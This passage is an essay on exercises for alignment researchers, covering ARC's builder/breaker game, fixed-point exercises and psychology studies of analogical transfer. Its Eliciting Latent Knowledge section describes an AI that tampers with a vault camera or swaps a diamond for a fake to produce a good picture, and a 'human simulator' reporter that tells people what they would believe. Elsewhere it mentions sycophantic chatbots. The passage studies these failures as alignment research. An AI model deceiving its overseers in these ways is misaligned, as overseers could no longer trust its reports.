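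A second reader described this as a personal block. They wanted to develop their own fragile new ideas while everyone around them took words like "reward" and "objective" for granted. But working alone was slow, brought little feedback and made it harder to keep up with the field. They suggested role-play, in which a person clearly marks when they enter and leave a frame. They had doubts even about this, because people absorb such assumptions without noticing, and deliberately not seeing something is very hard.

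Nobody in the exchange turned the suggestion into an exercise, but doing so wouldn't be difficult. A group could write down the frame and a finishing time, then spend twenty minutes discussing a chatbot that flatters its users without using the words "reward", "objective" or "agent". They might have to talk about it as ecologists would. When time is up, they translate what they said back into the usual terms and keep whatever doesn't translate. If they treat the chatbot as an organism that lives on attention, they may ask what else competes for that attention, a question they would be less likely to think of when talking about reward. Agreeing on a finishing time matters because participants can then drop the ecological frame without having to argue that it was false.

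### Builder and breaker

One of the hardest exercises on Ngo's list is to enter a competition run by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem behind the competition and a method for working on it. The method is a game in which a builder proposes a solution and a breaker describes how it might fail. ARC recommends the report as the clearest way to understand how it does research.

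The report describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, whose sensors and machinery protect a diamond. An AI controls the machinery. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and picks a sequence that leads to a good picture. But the picture also looks good if the AI replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera. The AI predicts the picture correctly even in these cases, so information about the tampering must be somewhere in its calculations. The builder has to find a way to train a "reporter", an extra output of the same network, that truthfully answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

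Each round has five steps. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker invents a test case, a hypothetical world in which the strategy might fail. The builder describes the honest reporter that training should produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. Finally, the builder can argue that the breaker's story is implausible, for example by asking for details until they contradict each other. If the builder succeeds, the breaker has to find a new test case. Otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

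The breaker needs a clear-cut case, in which the model understands the question, has the information to answer it correctly, and still gives an answer that is plainly wrong about something concrete. The case doesn't have to be likely. ARC wants strategies that work in the worst case, so a single possible failure is enough.

| Builder's strategy | Breaker's reply |
|---|---|
| Train the reporter on easy cases, where people can see what happened | It learns to say what a person watching the video would believe |
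| Have someone operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then reveal the truth | It learns to reason like a person who checks for every trick that people could think of, and misses the rest |
| Use AI assistants to teach people what the vault's AI has learned | Teaching people may cost far more computation than training the AI did, so they never catch up |
| Search directly for the model of the world with which people would predict best | That model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, so people can't use it to answer the question |

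The bad reporter is much the same in the first three rounds. Christiano and colleagues call it the human simulator, because it works out what a person would believe and reports that. The honest alternative is the direct translator, which converts the AI's picture of events into human terms. A builder who notices the pattern can stop inventing strategies one by one and ask of each new idea where in training the human simulator would do worse than the direct translator. She can also ignore many details of the AI assistants, which the report leaves vague because Christiano and colleagues believe their counterexample works however the builder fills them in. This is Wentworth's first step, with an argument in place of a proof.

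So builder/breaker can produce something like a frame from a series of failures, though it may not have done so here. The rounds are a tidy presentation by people who already knew the conclusion, and the report acknowledges that many researchers had described similar problems over the previous ten years.

### Playing with the whole problem

ARC used the game on one part of alignment. *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* (June 2023) applies it to the whole problem of surviving artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what a human mind can. In the builder phase, the participant writes a plausible story of how humanity avoids extinction or loss of control. In the breaker phase, she makes the story more concrete until she finds a serious flaw. Then she repairs the story and starts again.

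The example is an oracle, an AI that only makes predictions. The builder says it will be useful, and safe because it never acts. The breaker points out that six months later a rival company could build an AI that does act, and a safe oracle does nothing to stop this. The builder then suggests using the oracle to predict whether a research programme will end in catastrophe and which arguments would persuade a rival to stop.

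A participant who can't think of a proposal describes how she expects things to go wrong and looks for a fix, or borrows an idea from an optimist. If she can't find a flaw in the proposal, she gives it to other people to criticise. If it seems beyond repair even after she has talked to people who like similar ideas, she has finished the exercise and can start on another. She is also supposed to put aside what cleverer people think, because the exercise is meant to develop her own views.

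The exercise is meant to make up for missing feedback. Young scientists acquire judgment by trying things that don't work, but nobody can try things on an AGI that doesn't exist. After enough rounds, the participant should see the same flaws recurring, and those are the hard parts of the problem. But the feedback comes from the participant's imagination, or her friends', so a flaw may recur only because they all find it easy to imagine.

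Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, had described much the same exercise in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022). "Deconfusion" is the field's word for learning to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense", a phrase quoted on LessWrong's *Deconfusion* page. Demski prefers to see the game as cooperative, with builder and breaker mapping the same territory. Each guards against one kind of mistake, either accepting a bad plan or rejecting a good one. A good breaker looks for the objection that rules out as many similar plans as possible. If she can find only fiddly technical faults, that is an encouraging sign for the plan.

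His version also instructs players who have a vague but plausible plan to ask which terms they would have to define more rigorously before they could judge it. They then try to define those terms and check whether the definitions depend on further terms that nobody understands.

The repaired oracle plan depends on what counts as an accurate prediction. If the oracle warns that a project will end in disaster, the people running it may stop, and the warning turns out false. "Accurate" could therefore mean accurate if nobody hears the prediction, or accurate after everybody has heard it. Training an oracle for the second kind of accuracy rewards predictions that come true because people hear them. The plan relied on the oracle not acting, but giving such predictions is a way of acting. Judging the plan has led the participant to ask how predictions affect what they predict.

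Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, objected that the game leads people astray because they keep assuming that each speculative danger is real, until they are considering only a tiny, contorted set of the possible solutions. Suppose someone proposes rewarding an AI whenever it approaches a diamond. The breaker replies that the AI might come to care about the reward instead of the diamond, and the players conclude that ordinary training won't work. Turner would rather ask which training settings lead to each outcome, and he thinks researchers could find out a good deal by experiment.

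Demski replied that the builder may answer in this way, and that if an assumption is testable, the next move can be to test it. Counterexamples also needn't be decisive. If a plan needs at least one head in ten coin tosses, it will fail about once in a thousand tries, which may be too often, but with a billion tosses the breaker's objection is negligible. Demski admitted he is biased against testing assumptions by experiment, because he doesn't see how to extend results from today's systems to far more capable ones. Turner accepted most of this and said he was criticising the game as he remembered people playing it.

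Turner seems right about the practice. Saying that something could happen is much easier than showing that it won't, which favors the breaker, especially under ARC's worst-case rule. For someone who wants a new frame, ending with the question "under what conditions does this happen?" is also more productive than ending with a rejected proposal, since the answer would be a list of mediators.

### How often to play, and a box to avoid

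Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had tried to solve alignment for about a decade when he published *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* in November 2025. He recommends that researchers play builder/breaker five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. A newcomer might break five proposals, do something else for a while, then invent one or two and break those, along with some from the literature. He considers this one of his few most important pieces of advice.

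He tells beginners to work on complete proposals, because otherwise they won't learn about shell games. He doesn't explain the term, but presumably he means plans whose hard part is always in whichever component nobody is examining.

When a proposal fails, he wants people to generalise much further than seems reasonable, by claiming that no proposal can work unless it does a certain thing, and then to attack that claim. In the SmartVault problem, for example, someone might declare after the early rounds that no strategy can work unless the training data includes cases in which the human simulator gives a worse answer than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues spend part of their report on a reply to this, which is that training could favour the direct translator for some other reason, such as a penalty on certain kinds of calculation, even if both reporters gave identical answers.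 The generalisation is false, but by refuting it the player discovers that there are two kinds of strategy, one that changes the data and one that changes which solutions training prefers.

Benson-Tilsen also warns against the "Outside the Box" box. Researchers need to doubt the field's assumptions, but many settle for the easiest doubt, such as asking what alignment even is, or alignment to what. He thinks these are important questions without satisfactory answers, but people often ask them to avoid hearing what somebody in the field has learned. One sign of such a doubt is that it applies equally to every proposal and so exposes no particular weakness in any of them. A participant who asks what "prediction" means after watching the oracle plan fail has a better doubt, because she can say which step of the plan depends on the answer.

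He says that he offers all of this without evidence, that it is what he could write down in a day, and that he doesn't know whether his mentoring has worked. He uses "five or ten times" for emphasis, and nobody has measured what the extra rounds achieve.

### The alien computer

Benson-Tilsen wrote an exercise of his own in April 2024, *Koan divining alien datastructures from RAM activations*. A koan is a riddle that Zen teachers set their students. In this one, you are exploring the ruins of an alien civilisation and find a working computer. You can see electrical charges changing in complicated patterns in what seems to be its memory, but you don't know what they mean. How could you find out what program the computer is running?

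Most of the text is a dialogue between Red, who sets the problem, and Blue, who tries to solve it. Many of Blue's ideas come from a real participant, Joss Oliver. Red soon makes the puzzle more definite. Blue's friend Green, who has never heard of hash tables or anything like them, is watching a computer that uses one. Blue has to give advice that would help Green discover hash tables faster, without simply explaining them. The advice must also be useful to someone with the alien computer, whose method of storing data no human knows yet.

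A hash table stores each item at a position that the program calculates from the item, so it can find the item again without searching. With eight positions and the rule "divide by eight and take the remainder", the numbers 3 and 11 both go to position 3, where the program needs some way to keep both, and 20 goes to position 4. If the table grows to sixteen positions, the program divides by sixteen instead, and 11 moves to position 11. Someone watching the memory sees only charges that appear in scattered places and are occasionally all rearranged. In many real programs, the rule also changes each time the program starts.

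Blue suggests looking for correlations in the memory, and Red points out that this is one strategy, getting the idea from the data. Green could also try combining ideas Green already has, ask other people for theirs, or practise on easier mysteries. When Blue runs out of suggestions, Red gives the strange hint that nobody ever works out what the alien computer is doing, yet people in the year 3000 will call its method "J-trees".

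Blue reasons that if humans have a name for the method, they must have invented it, probably because they worked with computers and needed it. Green should therefore stop staring at the memory and program a computer to do something useful and difficult. Suppose Green has to process 10,000 items and check whether each one has come up before. Comparing every item with all the earlier ones takes up to about 50 million comparisons. Someone who has waited for those comparisons to finish has a good reason to invent a hash table, which needs only about one look-up per item.

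Red admits that giving this advice is cheating a little, and that hints can give away more or less of the answer. "Do hard things" reveals almost nothing about hash tables, while a task full of duplicate items reveals a lot. "Program a computer so that it is very useful to a large business" falls in between, which Red thinks is about right. A small hint of the right kind saves Green most of the search but still leaves Green to do the thinking.

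The koan also has a stricter test for success than prediction. Green might train a neural network to forecast the next state of the memory and still not know what a hash table is. Someone who understands hash tables can build one from scratch, adapt the idea to another purpose and explain it in a few paragraphs.

The argument is persuasive about hash tables, whose history we know, but Benson-Tilsen's real subject is minds. He uses the koan to argue that studying neurons is a poor way to find the concepts we lack. For minds, the equivalent of programming a computer is to think hard about difficult things, observe and deliberately alter one's own thinking, and look for the principles behind it. Even Blue complains that this sounds like mindfulness. The comparison also fails in practice, because Green can see from a slow program that something is missing, while a person with a mistaken theory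 of her own mind may go on thinking as well as she did before. Readers questioned the premise too. One asked how you would even know that the object is a computer, which Green's advice assumes.

### Thirty exercises with a common pattern

People who want to study the theory of agents often ask what mathematics to learn. In *Fixed Point Exercises*, Garrabrant (2018) says one answer is to learn enough to understand every fixed-point theorem. A fixed point of a function *f* is an input *x* for which *f*(*x*) = *x*. His sequence, *Fixed Points*, has about 30 exercises in three sets, followed by an explanation of what they have in common and examples of research that uses it. The explanation, *Fixed Point Discussion*, opens with a warning that it will spoil the exercises.

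The first problem in Garrabrant and Eisenstat's *Topological Fixed Point Exercises* doesn't mention fixed points. It describes a path made of several edges, with a blue point at the left end and a green one at the right. The reader colours each of the other points blue or green and has to show that an odd number of edges have ends of different colours. From left to right, the colour changes at each of those edges and nowhere else. Since it starts blue and ends green, it must change an odd number of times.

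This leads to a theorem about fixed points. Take a continuous function *f* that maps every number from 0 to 1 to a number in the same range. Divide the range into small steps, and colour each dividing point, including the two ends, blue if *f*(*x*) is larger than *x* and green otherwise. The right end is always green. If the left end is green, then *f*(0) = 0, so 0 is a fixed point. If it is blue, two neighbouring points must have different colours, and as the steps get smaller, such pairs close in on a point where *f*(*x*) = *x*.

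Anyone who has done this can return to the oracle. Let *p* be the probability of disaster that it announces, and *f*(*p*) the probability once people have heard the announcement. The announcement is accurate only if *f*(*p*) = *p*. If *f* is continuous, at least one value of *p* satisfies this.

Whether there is only one accurate announcement depends on how people react. If they respond to warnings by taking care, *f*(*p*) might be 0.8 − 0.6*p*, and the only accurate announcement is 50%. The oracle can find it by repeatedly correcting itself, going from 80% to 32%, then 61%, then 44%, and so on towards 50%. But a warning that a bank will fail may cause customers to withdraw their money. If *f*(*p*) is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, then 0%, 50% and 100% are all accurate, and accuracy alone gives the oracle no reason to prefer the announcement that saves the bank.

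Garrabrant places these cases in different families. Some theorems prove only that a fixed point exists, and give no way to find it or to choose among several. Others apply to functions that always bring points closer together by at least some constant factor. Such a function has exactly one fixed point, which can be reached by applying the function repeatedly. Another family, which includes Gödel's incompleteness theorem, involves applying a function to a description of itself. He notes that the main theorems come one each from algebra, analysis, topology, logic and combinatorics, and that fixed points underlie several results about agents that reason about themselves or one another.

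The exercises train a reader to spot the same pattern in several subjects before anyone names it. They also have an advantage over builder/breaker and the koan, because a wrong proof contains a faulty step that the reader or someone else can find. But they ask for a frame that somebody other than the reader already has. Garrabrant could pick the thirty problems because he already knew what they had in common.

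## Whether practice with a pattern carries over to new problems

Anyone who has worked through Garrabrant's thirty problems can probably spot a fixed point in another exercise like them, but an alignment theorist also needs to think of the idea a year later, in the middle of a problem that nobody has labelled. Psychologists use "transfer" to mean applying something learned in one setting to a problem in another, and "spontaneous retrieval" to mean recalling the relevant pattern without being told that it is relevant.

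Nobody appears to have run a controlled trial of any of the alignment exercises. But psychologists have often tested whether students who learn a pattern from a story will use it on a puzzle that looks quite different, and several of these experiments are fairly close to a step of the practicum.

### The general and the tumour

The puzzle in most of these experiments comes from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor wants to destroy a stomach tumour but can't operate. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so they are strong only where they meet. About one student in ten thinks of this without help.

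Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a story with the same structure. A general wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. The roads radiating from it are mined, and a large force would set off the mines, so he divides his army into small groups and sends them down all the roads at once.

In one experiment, 27 students memorised this story and two unrelated ones, supposedly as a test of recall, and then tried the tumour problem. The experimenters told 12 of them that one of the stories might give them a hint, and 11 of them found the solution. Three of the other 15 found it, but two of those three gave incomplete versions and said they had not considered using the stories, so perhaps only one of the 15 made the connection. Both groups remembered the general's story about equally well, so forgetting doesn't explain the difference.

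In the practicum's terms, most of these students could perform the action step but missed the trigger. As Wentworth guessed, noticing was the hard part. A participant in his exercises who has to find three stable equilibria already knows which pattern is relevant, much like the students with the hint. The answers on the forum are therefore evidence about how well people apply a pattern, which is the easier task.

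A little algebra separates the two. Let *b* be the share of people who solve the puzzle without any story, *h* the share who solve it after someone tells them to use the story, and *s* the share who solve it with the story but no hint. If a share *r* think of the story by themselves, and thinking of it helps them as much as being told, then

*s* = *b* + *r*(*h* − *b*), so *r* = (*s* − *b*) / (*h* − *b*).

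*Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) gives typical rates in the early experiments of about 10% for *b*, 75% for *h* and 30% for *s*. That makes *r* about 31%, so more than two thirds of the students who could have used the story never thought of it. Even 31% may be too high, because the story and the puzzle usually came one after the other in a single session, and some students may have guessed that the experimenter wanted them to connect the two.

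### What comparing cases adds

Reading a second story with the same pattern helps. In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (Gick and Holyoak, 1983), some students read about the general and also about a fire chief who puts out a blaze by having a circle of people throw their buckets of water all at once. They then described how the stories were alike. These students solved the tumour problem more often than students who had read one such story and an unrelated one, both before and after a hint. Gick and Holyoak proposed that comparing the stories leads people to form a schema, a general description of what the cases share.

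The benefit could have come from the second story or from the comparison. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, separated these effects with 77 students at the University of Michigan. Among those who read both stories, nine of the 19 who compared them solved the puzzle before any hint, against three of the 19 who only summarised them. After the hint, the groups were about level, at 68% and 74%. So the comparison mainly made students more likely to think of the pattern and did little for their ability to use it.

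The benefit disappeared in the next experiment, though. 97 students read two stories and then spent half an hour on a questionnaire for an unrelated study. Some tried the tumour problem straight afterwards and others a week later, in a different room. Only nine of the 97 solved it before the hint, no more than would have done so without any story, and those who had compared the stories did no better than the rest. An earlier study by Spencer and Weisberg had a similar result when a different person presented the puzzle as a class demonstration. Since waiting a week only slightly lowered the share who solved the problem before the hint, Catrambone and Holyoak mostly blame the change of setting, though they concede that a delay almost always brings some change of setting too.

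This is discouraging for the practicum, because people do the exercise on a forum, perhaps in an evening, and are supposed to use the frame at work months later.

Catrambone and Holyoak then made three changes. They reworded the puzzle so that the rays had to reach the tumour "all at once", a detail that matches the stories. They asked more pointed questions about each story's goal, obstacle and method, and about why it mattered that the soldiers or the water arrived together. They also added a third case, about an aquarium. With all three changes, 17 of 23 students solved the puzzle a week later without a hint.

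The last column below applies the formula for *r* to these results, with *b* at 10% throughout.

| Training and delay | Solved before hint | Solved in total | Estimated share who thought of the stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stories, no comparison, no delay | 16% | 74% | 9% |
| Two stories, compared, no delay | 47% | 68% | 64% |
| Two stories, compared, half an hour of other work | 11% | 71% | 2% |
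| Two stories, compared, one week | 7% | 47% | 0% |
| Three cases, pointed questions, reworded puzzle, one week | 74% | 91% | 79% |

The bottom row is the most encouraging result in this literature for anyone who writes exercises, but it rests on 23 people. The usual margin of error puts the success rate between about 54% and 87%, and all 23 had the fuller training, so they can only be compared with students in other experiments. A larger experiment by Catrambone and Holyoak, with a delay of half an hour at most, suggests which changes mattered. With pointed questions and a third case, the success rate was 18% under the old wording and 53% under the new. With vaguer questions and only two cases, it was 10% under the new wording. A high success rate seems to require both the new wording and the added training, although the statistical evidence that they reinforce each other is weak.

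The questions matter because people who are only asked how two stories are alike write down whatever similarities they notice. Many of the Michigan students mentioned that both stories had a hero who saved the day, which is true but doesn't help solve the doctor's problem.

*Learning and Transfer* (Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson, 2003) reports three experiments in which novices learned negotiation strategies from written cases, a task closer to working life than the tumour and fortress problems. Novices who compared two cases transferred the strategies markedly better than those who studied the same two separately, and more help with the comparison led to more transfer. In a later paper, Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison the best-established way to get people to recall a pattern of relations when they need it. They describe the research as inconsistent for other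 methods, such as explaining examples to oneself and assigning stories to a list of themes. Assigning stories to themes is similar to taking a research finding through a list of frames.

Wentworth's participants produce three examples but never have to compare them. Adding a comparison would take a few minutes. They could ask what goes up and down in each example, what brings it back when it is too high, and what brings it back when it is too low. Korzekwa cleans his flat when the mess gets bad and lets things slide when it doesn't. In Habryka's example of burning houses, firefighters put fires out and careless people keep starting new ones. In the anonymous participant's example of light on the forest floor, younger trees grow into the gap when a tree falls and lets in light, and some of the lower leaves die when the shade gets too deep. In all three cases, something responds to deviations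 in both directions. Habryka's heavy rock has no answer to the last question, since nothing replaces a piece that breaks off. The comparison would have exposed this mistake, which he had to find for himself.

### Examples that look like the problem

Students do much better when the example resembles the puzzle. Holyoak and Koh compared students from sections of a psychology course whose textbook explains the tumour problem, with a picture, with students from sections that didn't use that book. Three to seven days after the first group had discussed the problem in class, both groups came to the laboratory for what they thought was an unrelated experiment. They had to repair the broken filament of an expensive, sealed lightbulb with a laser, which at full strength would shatter the glass. As in the tumour problem, the solution is to use several weak beams from different directions. Of the 21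 students whose book covered the tumour problem, 81% found this solution without a hint, compared with 10% of the ten other students. Most of those who failed hadn't learned the original solution either.

The setting had changed and days had passed, as in the experiment where almost everyone failed, but a laser is much more like an X-ray than an army is.

Holyoak and Koh call a feature structural if changing it would change which solutions work, and a surface feature otherwise. Whether the target is a fortress or a tumour is a surface feature, but having only one source of rays is structural because the solution then fails. They propose that each feature two situations share, of either kind, adds a little to the chance of recalling one while looking at the other, and that recall happens once the total passes some threshold. Distant examples are hard to recall because they share only structural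 features. In a second experiment, both kinds of feature affected whether students thought of the earlier case unprompted, but once someone had pointed out the case, structural features mattered more than surface ones.

In the practicum, Wentworth's rule about new examples keeps a participant from associating the frame only with marbles or markets, but it also steers her away from examples in her own field. If surface resemblance helps people recall a pattern this much, someone who hopes to think of bistability while looking at a training run should include some training runs among her examples.

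But she shouldn't use only examples from close to home. Surface features remind people of useless cases as easily as useful ones. Holyoak and Koh cite an experiment by Thomas Gilovich in which superficial resemblances to real political crises swayed people's advice on imaginary ones. A set with one example from close to home and two from far away might give her both the cue and the general idea. This is a guess, because neither of Holyoak and Koh's experiments tried such a mixture.

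### Using a pattern after it comes to mind

Novick and Holyoak (1991) distinguish three steps in solving a problem by analogy, which are retrieving an earlier problem, mapping its parts onto the new one, and adapting the old solution until it works. Mapping and adapting correspond roughly to Wentworth's action step, and people can fail at either. Novick and Holyoak also suggest that people can form a schema through the act of solving a problem by analogy.

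Some of Gick and Holyoak's students thought aloud, which shows where they got stuck. One had read a version of the story in which the general finds a single unguarded road. She matched the fortress to the tumour and the mined roads to the healthy tissue, and concluded correctly that the doctor needed one open route. But she gave up because she couldn't think of any way into the body that didn't pass through tissue. Others given the same story thought of the oesophagus. Her mapping was correct, but she either didn't know or didn't recall that the oesophagus is an open route to the stomach.

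Another student compared the general's situation with the doctor's at a much more abstract level. He reasoned that the general had some extra information, so perhaps the doctor might get some too. This gave him no way to solve the doctor's problem. Describing a misaligned model's answers as a dynamic equilibrium is unhelpful in the same way, since the description fits but doesn't suggest what to do.

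How well the parts correspond also matters. *Analogical Problem Solving* reports an experiment with 143 students in which one group read about the attack on the fortress. A second group read a story in which the general again sends small groups down every road, but to stage a parade that the whole country can see. Students could reread the story and knew that it might help. Of those with the attack story, 76% found at least part of the solution, compared with 49% with the parade story and 8% with no story. The parade story helped even though its general had a purpose unrelated to the students' problem. This is encouraging for people who apply a frame from economics to neural networks, though it will probably transfer less well than a frame from a more similar problem.

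The same experiment suggests a drawback. Not counting the converging-rays solution, students with no story proposed 2.12 solutions each on average, and those with the attack story proposed 1.17. Among students with no story, 28% suggested shielding the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 2% of those with the attack story. A student in an earlier experiment said he liked his first solution so much that he found it hard to think of others. This could be harmless if students stopped because they had a good answer, though they had been told to write down every idea they had. An alignment theorist usually can't tell whether her first answer is good, so if she wants several candidate frames, it may be wise to write down her own descriptions of a problem before she consults anybody's list.

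Mistakes can also carry over to a new problem. In another of these experiments, students read only the general's problem and had to solve it before they saw the tumour problem. Of the 24 who proposed sending small groups down one road, one after another, ten went on to suggest spreading the radiation out over time, compared with three of the other 21. This doesn't work, because the rays still affect the healthy tissue as much as the tumour. The students were supposed to write down every idea, so some may not have believed their suggestion would work.

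That experiment bears on whether people should invent their own material, as the practicum requires. Twenty-two of the students thought of dividing the army among the roads, and nine of them (41%) then solved the tumour problem, compared with 76% of students who were given the general's solution. Ten of the 22 solutions were vague about whether the groups arrive together, or had them meet outside the fortress first, which rays can't do. The students had about three ideas each in total, and the other ideas may also have distracted them from the right one.

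On the other hand, when Catrambone and Holyoak had students solve the aquarium case instead of reading it, 10 of 12 solved the tumour problem a week later, compared with 7 of 11 who had read it. The difference is too small to mean much, but working out the answer themselves did no apparent harm. Those students had already studied two finished cases, and they all read the correct solution afterwards. Participants in the practicum get a model case at the start, the marble in the bowl, but nobody reliably tells them whether their own examples are right.

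### Prompts for framing a problem

Designers and engineers teach problem framing more directly, using tools with prompts for listing the parts of a problem or instructions for looking at it in a certain way. They use "frame" a little more loosely than Wentworth does, but they also want a description that determines which solutions people will consider.

In *Framing Creative Work* (2021), MacNeil, Ding and colleagues first studied 88 students in a design course on transport. The instructor gave them a template: how might we make some change, so that some group of people can reach some goal, in the face of some obstacle? The students handed in 41 problem statements, mostly written in pairs. Eight of the 17 statements that followed the template named an obstacle, and none of the other 24 did. Almost all of the statements included a goal.

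The careful students may also have been the ones who used the template, so these numbers don't show that it helped. Most students had ignored it, and even those who followed it often left out something important. The researchers therefore built ProbLib, a web tool with more explicit guidance. It has separate boxes for obstacles, goals, the people affected and the context, and menus for combining them into a statement. In a randomised experiment, 73 university students, most with no design experience, spent ten minutes writing statements about problems caused by Covid-19, either with the tool or in an empty text box. Two designers then rated each student's favourite statement from 1 to 5. The average was 2.16 with the tool, which is still low, and 1.6 without it, a respectable difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation.

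Both groups had received the same lesson on the four parts of a problem, with definitions and examples, but the second group had no reminder on the screen while they worked. This looks a lot like the case of the general and the tumour, in that students have the knowledge but don't use it until something prompts them.

It's less clear that anyone became better at framing. The students had the tool in front of them when they wrote the statements that the designers rated, and nobody tested them afterwards without it. MacNeil and colleagues point out that framing a real design problem can take weeks or months. In the ProbLib group, more students agreed than disagreed that they had run out of ideas by the end of the ten minutes. One student in that group made 18 statements fairly mechanically, by recombining just four groups of people with other components.

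Other tools push people towards an unfamiliar view of the problem. In *Examining the Effect of a Paradigm-Relatedness Problem-Framing Tool on Idea Generation* (2017), Rechkemmer, Makhlouf and colleagues asked 45 high-school students for ways to help inexperienced people travel on snow. After each student had drawn five ideas, the researchers offered two sets of strategies. The radical strategies were to assume an unlimited budget, use technology that doesn't exist yet or disregard a key constraint. The incremental strategies were roughly the opposite. Students rated their own ideas and were supposed to choose the set that would push them the other way, then draw five more.

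The researchers scored each idea from 1, for something like ordinary skis, to 4, for something that changes the problem, such as moving to a place where it never snows. Of the 30 students who took the radical set, 29 proposed more radical ideas, and the group's average score rose from 1.99 to 3.06. One student went from proposing skis with brakes to proposing an escalator up the hill. Of the 15 who took the incremental set, only seven shifted in the intended direction, and the average hardly changed.

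The study had no control group, which matters more than usual because anyone asked for five more ideas after using up the obvious ones is likely to suggest something stranger. Some of the radical group's shift would probably have happened without any tool. The same tendency may explain why the incremental set failed, since it was meant to elicit more conventional ideas. The scoring also gives high marks for ignoring the assumptions of the problem, which students using the radical set were told to do, so the scores partly measure whether students followed instructions. A higher score also doesn't mean a better idea, as Rechkemmer and colleagues emphasise.

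Still, when the same group had earlier hidden the framing in the wording of the problem, many students changed their ideas only slightly or not at all. An explicit instruction may work better than an implicit one, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### From students to researchers

Nearly all of these people were students who spent minutes on a puzzle whose answer the experimenter knew. There are reasons to expect researchers to do better. They can search their memory on purpose, they know far more about their subject, and they work on a problem for years, so they may come across the right pattern while they are still thinking about the problem.

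The evidence on that last advantage is mixed. Gick and Holyoak had 20 students work on the tumour problem for ten minutes before reading the general's story. Afterwards 35% solved it without a hint, about the same as students who read the story first, so having an open problem in mind didn't make them more likely to notice the connection. Christensen and Schunn (2005) used other insight puzzles and found that participants solved more of their unsolved problems after encountering an analogous cue than after distractor tasks, even though they didn't know that anything they met later would be relevant. This is closer to a researcher's situation than the usual design is, though a researcher may wait longer for a cue than an experimental session lasts.

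Other differences make the task harder for a researcher. She knows hundreds of patterns, most of them irrelevant, whereas some of the students had only one story to remember. Adding two unrelated stories may have lowered the share of students who solved the tumour problem without a hint, which was 43% in the experiment with no extra stories and 20% in the one with two, but the samples were too small to be confident of the difference.

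Her research problem also takes many steps, while the tumour problem needs only a single insight. Transfer is less dependable between puzzles with many steps. *Analogical Problem Solving* mentions two studies of such puzzles. In one, about getting travellers across a river, people did better on the second version only if someone explained how its parts matched those of the first. In the other, practice carried over between versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs.

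A researcher also has nobody to reword the problem for her, whereas in the most successful experiment the puzzle's text included the requirement that the rays arrive all at once. She writes her own description, usually in the vocabulary of her field, which may hide the feature her problem shares with some distant case. She could try rewriting it without technical nouns, saying only what changes, what resists the change and what happens when the pressure stops. For example, "forty examples undo the effect of thousands" might remind her of a case that "rapid realignment under benign fine-tuning" would not.

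She can also give herself the hint by checking a new problem against a list of frames. The students given the hint did well partly because they had only three stories to check, and Gick and Holyoak doubted that anyone could do the same in ordinary life, where almost anything in memory might be relevant. But the Framing Practicum has only eleven frames, few enough to go through in an afternoon, so if she keeps the list on her desk, it matters very little whether the right frame comes to mind unprompted.

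But the hint also told the students that one of the stories would probably help, which a list of frames doesn't do. Suppose one of the eleven frames is useful for a researcher's problem, and she recognises it 90% of the time. If each of the other ten also seems to fit 30% of the time, she ends up on average with 0.9 useful frames and three misleading ones. Researchers can't estimate how often misleading frames seem to fit from these experiments, which mostly measure how often people use a pattern that works and seldom how often they use one that doesn't. Following a false analogy does little harm to a student in an experiment, but it could waste a year of a researcher's work.

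The experiments with stories also provide little evidence about frame generation, because somebody always supplied the pattern, or at least a problem the experimenter had chosen because it contained the pattern. The work on design tools is more relevant, but researchers rated the students' problem statements or how unusual their ideas were, and nobody found out whether a new framing led to a better solution.

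A trial on researchers would not be hard to design. Half of the volunteers would do a practicum with pointed comparisons, and half would read about the same frames. A month later, in what looks like an unrelated survey, everyone would get short, unlabelled research puzzles, including some that only appear to fit the frames. Suppose the exercise raised the rate of unprompted recognition from 10% to 40%, which is roughly the gain from comparing two stories when the puzzle came immediately afterwards. The trial would then need about 32 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The total of 64 is about three times the number of people who answered Wentworth's most popular exercise.

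## Using language models to propose frames

A researcher can go through eleven frames in an afternoon, but a language model will propose more whenever she asks. How useful those frames are depends a lot on how she prompts the model.

### A procedure

A researcher should write down her own frames before asking a language model for more, because people who have just read a good solution tend to propose fewer alternatives. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), participants who relied heavily on AI drafts wrote less diverse stories, although they may have had fewer ideas to begin with.

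Next she describes the phenomenon without its usual vocabulary. For sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are wrong, she might write: "An adviser answers a question correctly when simply asked. If the person asking first mentions believing a wrong answer, the adviser often gives that answer instead." Because the description leaves out words like "sycophancy" and "reward", the model is less likely to repeat what the literature already says about them.

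Then she asks for frames from other fields. Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) found in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* that a general request for ideas from elsewhere isn't enough. In 150 attempts at a research problem, models that had to borrow from other fields used only seven or eight different fields. That number rose about three and a half times when the model first listed the objects in the problem and the relations between them, then looked for a field where the same relations hold. For example, signals from inside the brain spread through tissue and overlap at sensors on the scalp, much as earthquake waves spread through rock and overlap at seismometers. This analogy led the model to a method for locating earthquakes relative to one another, which might also work for brain activity.

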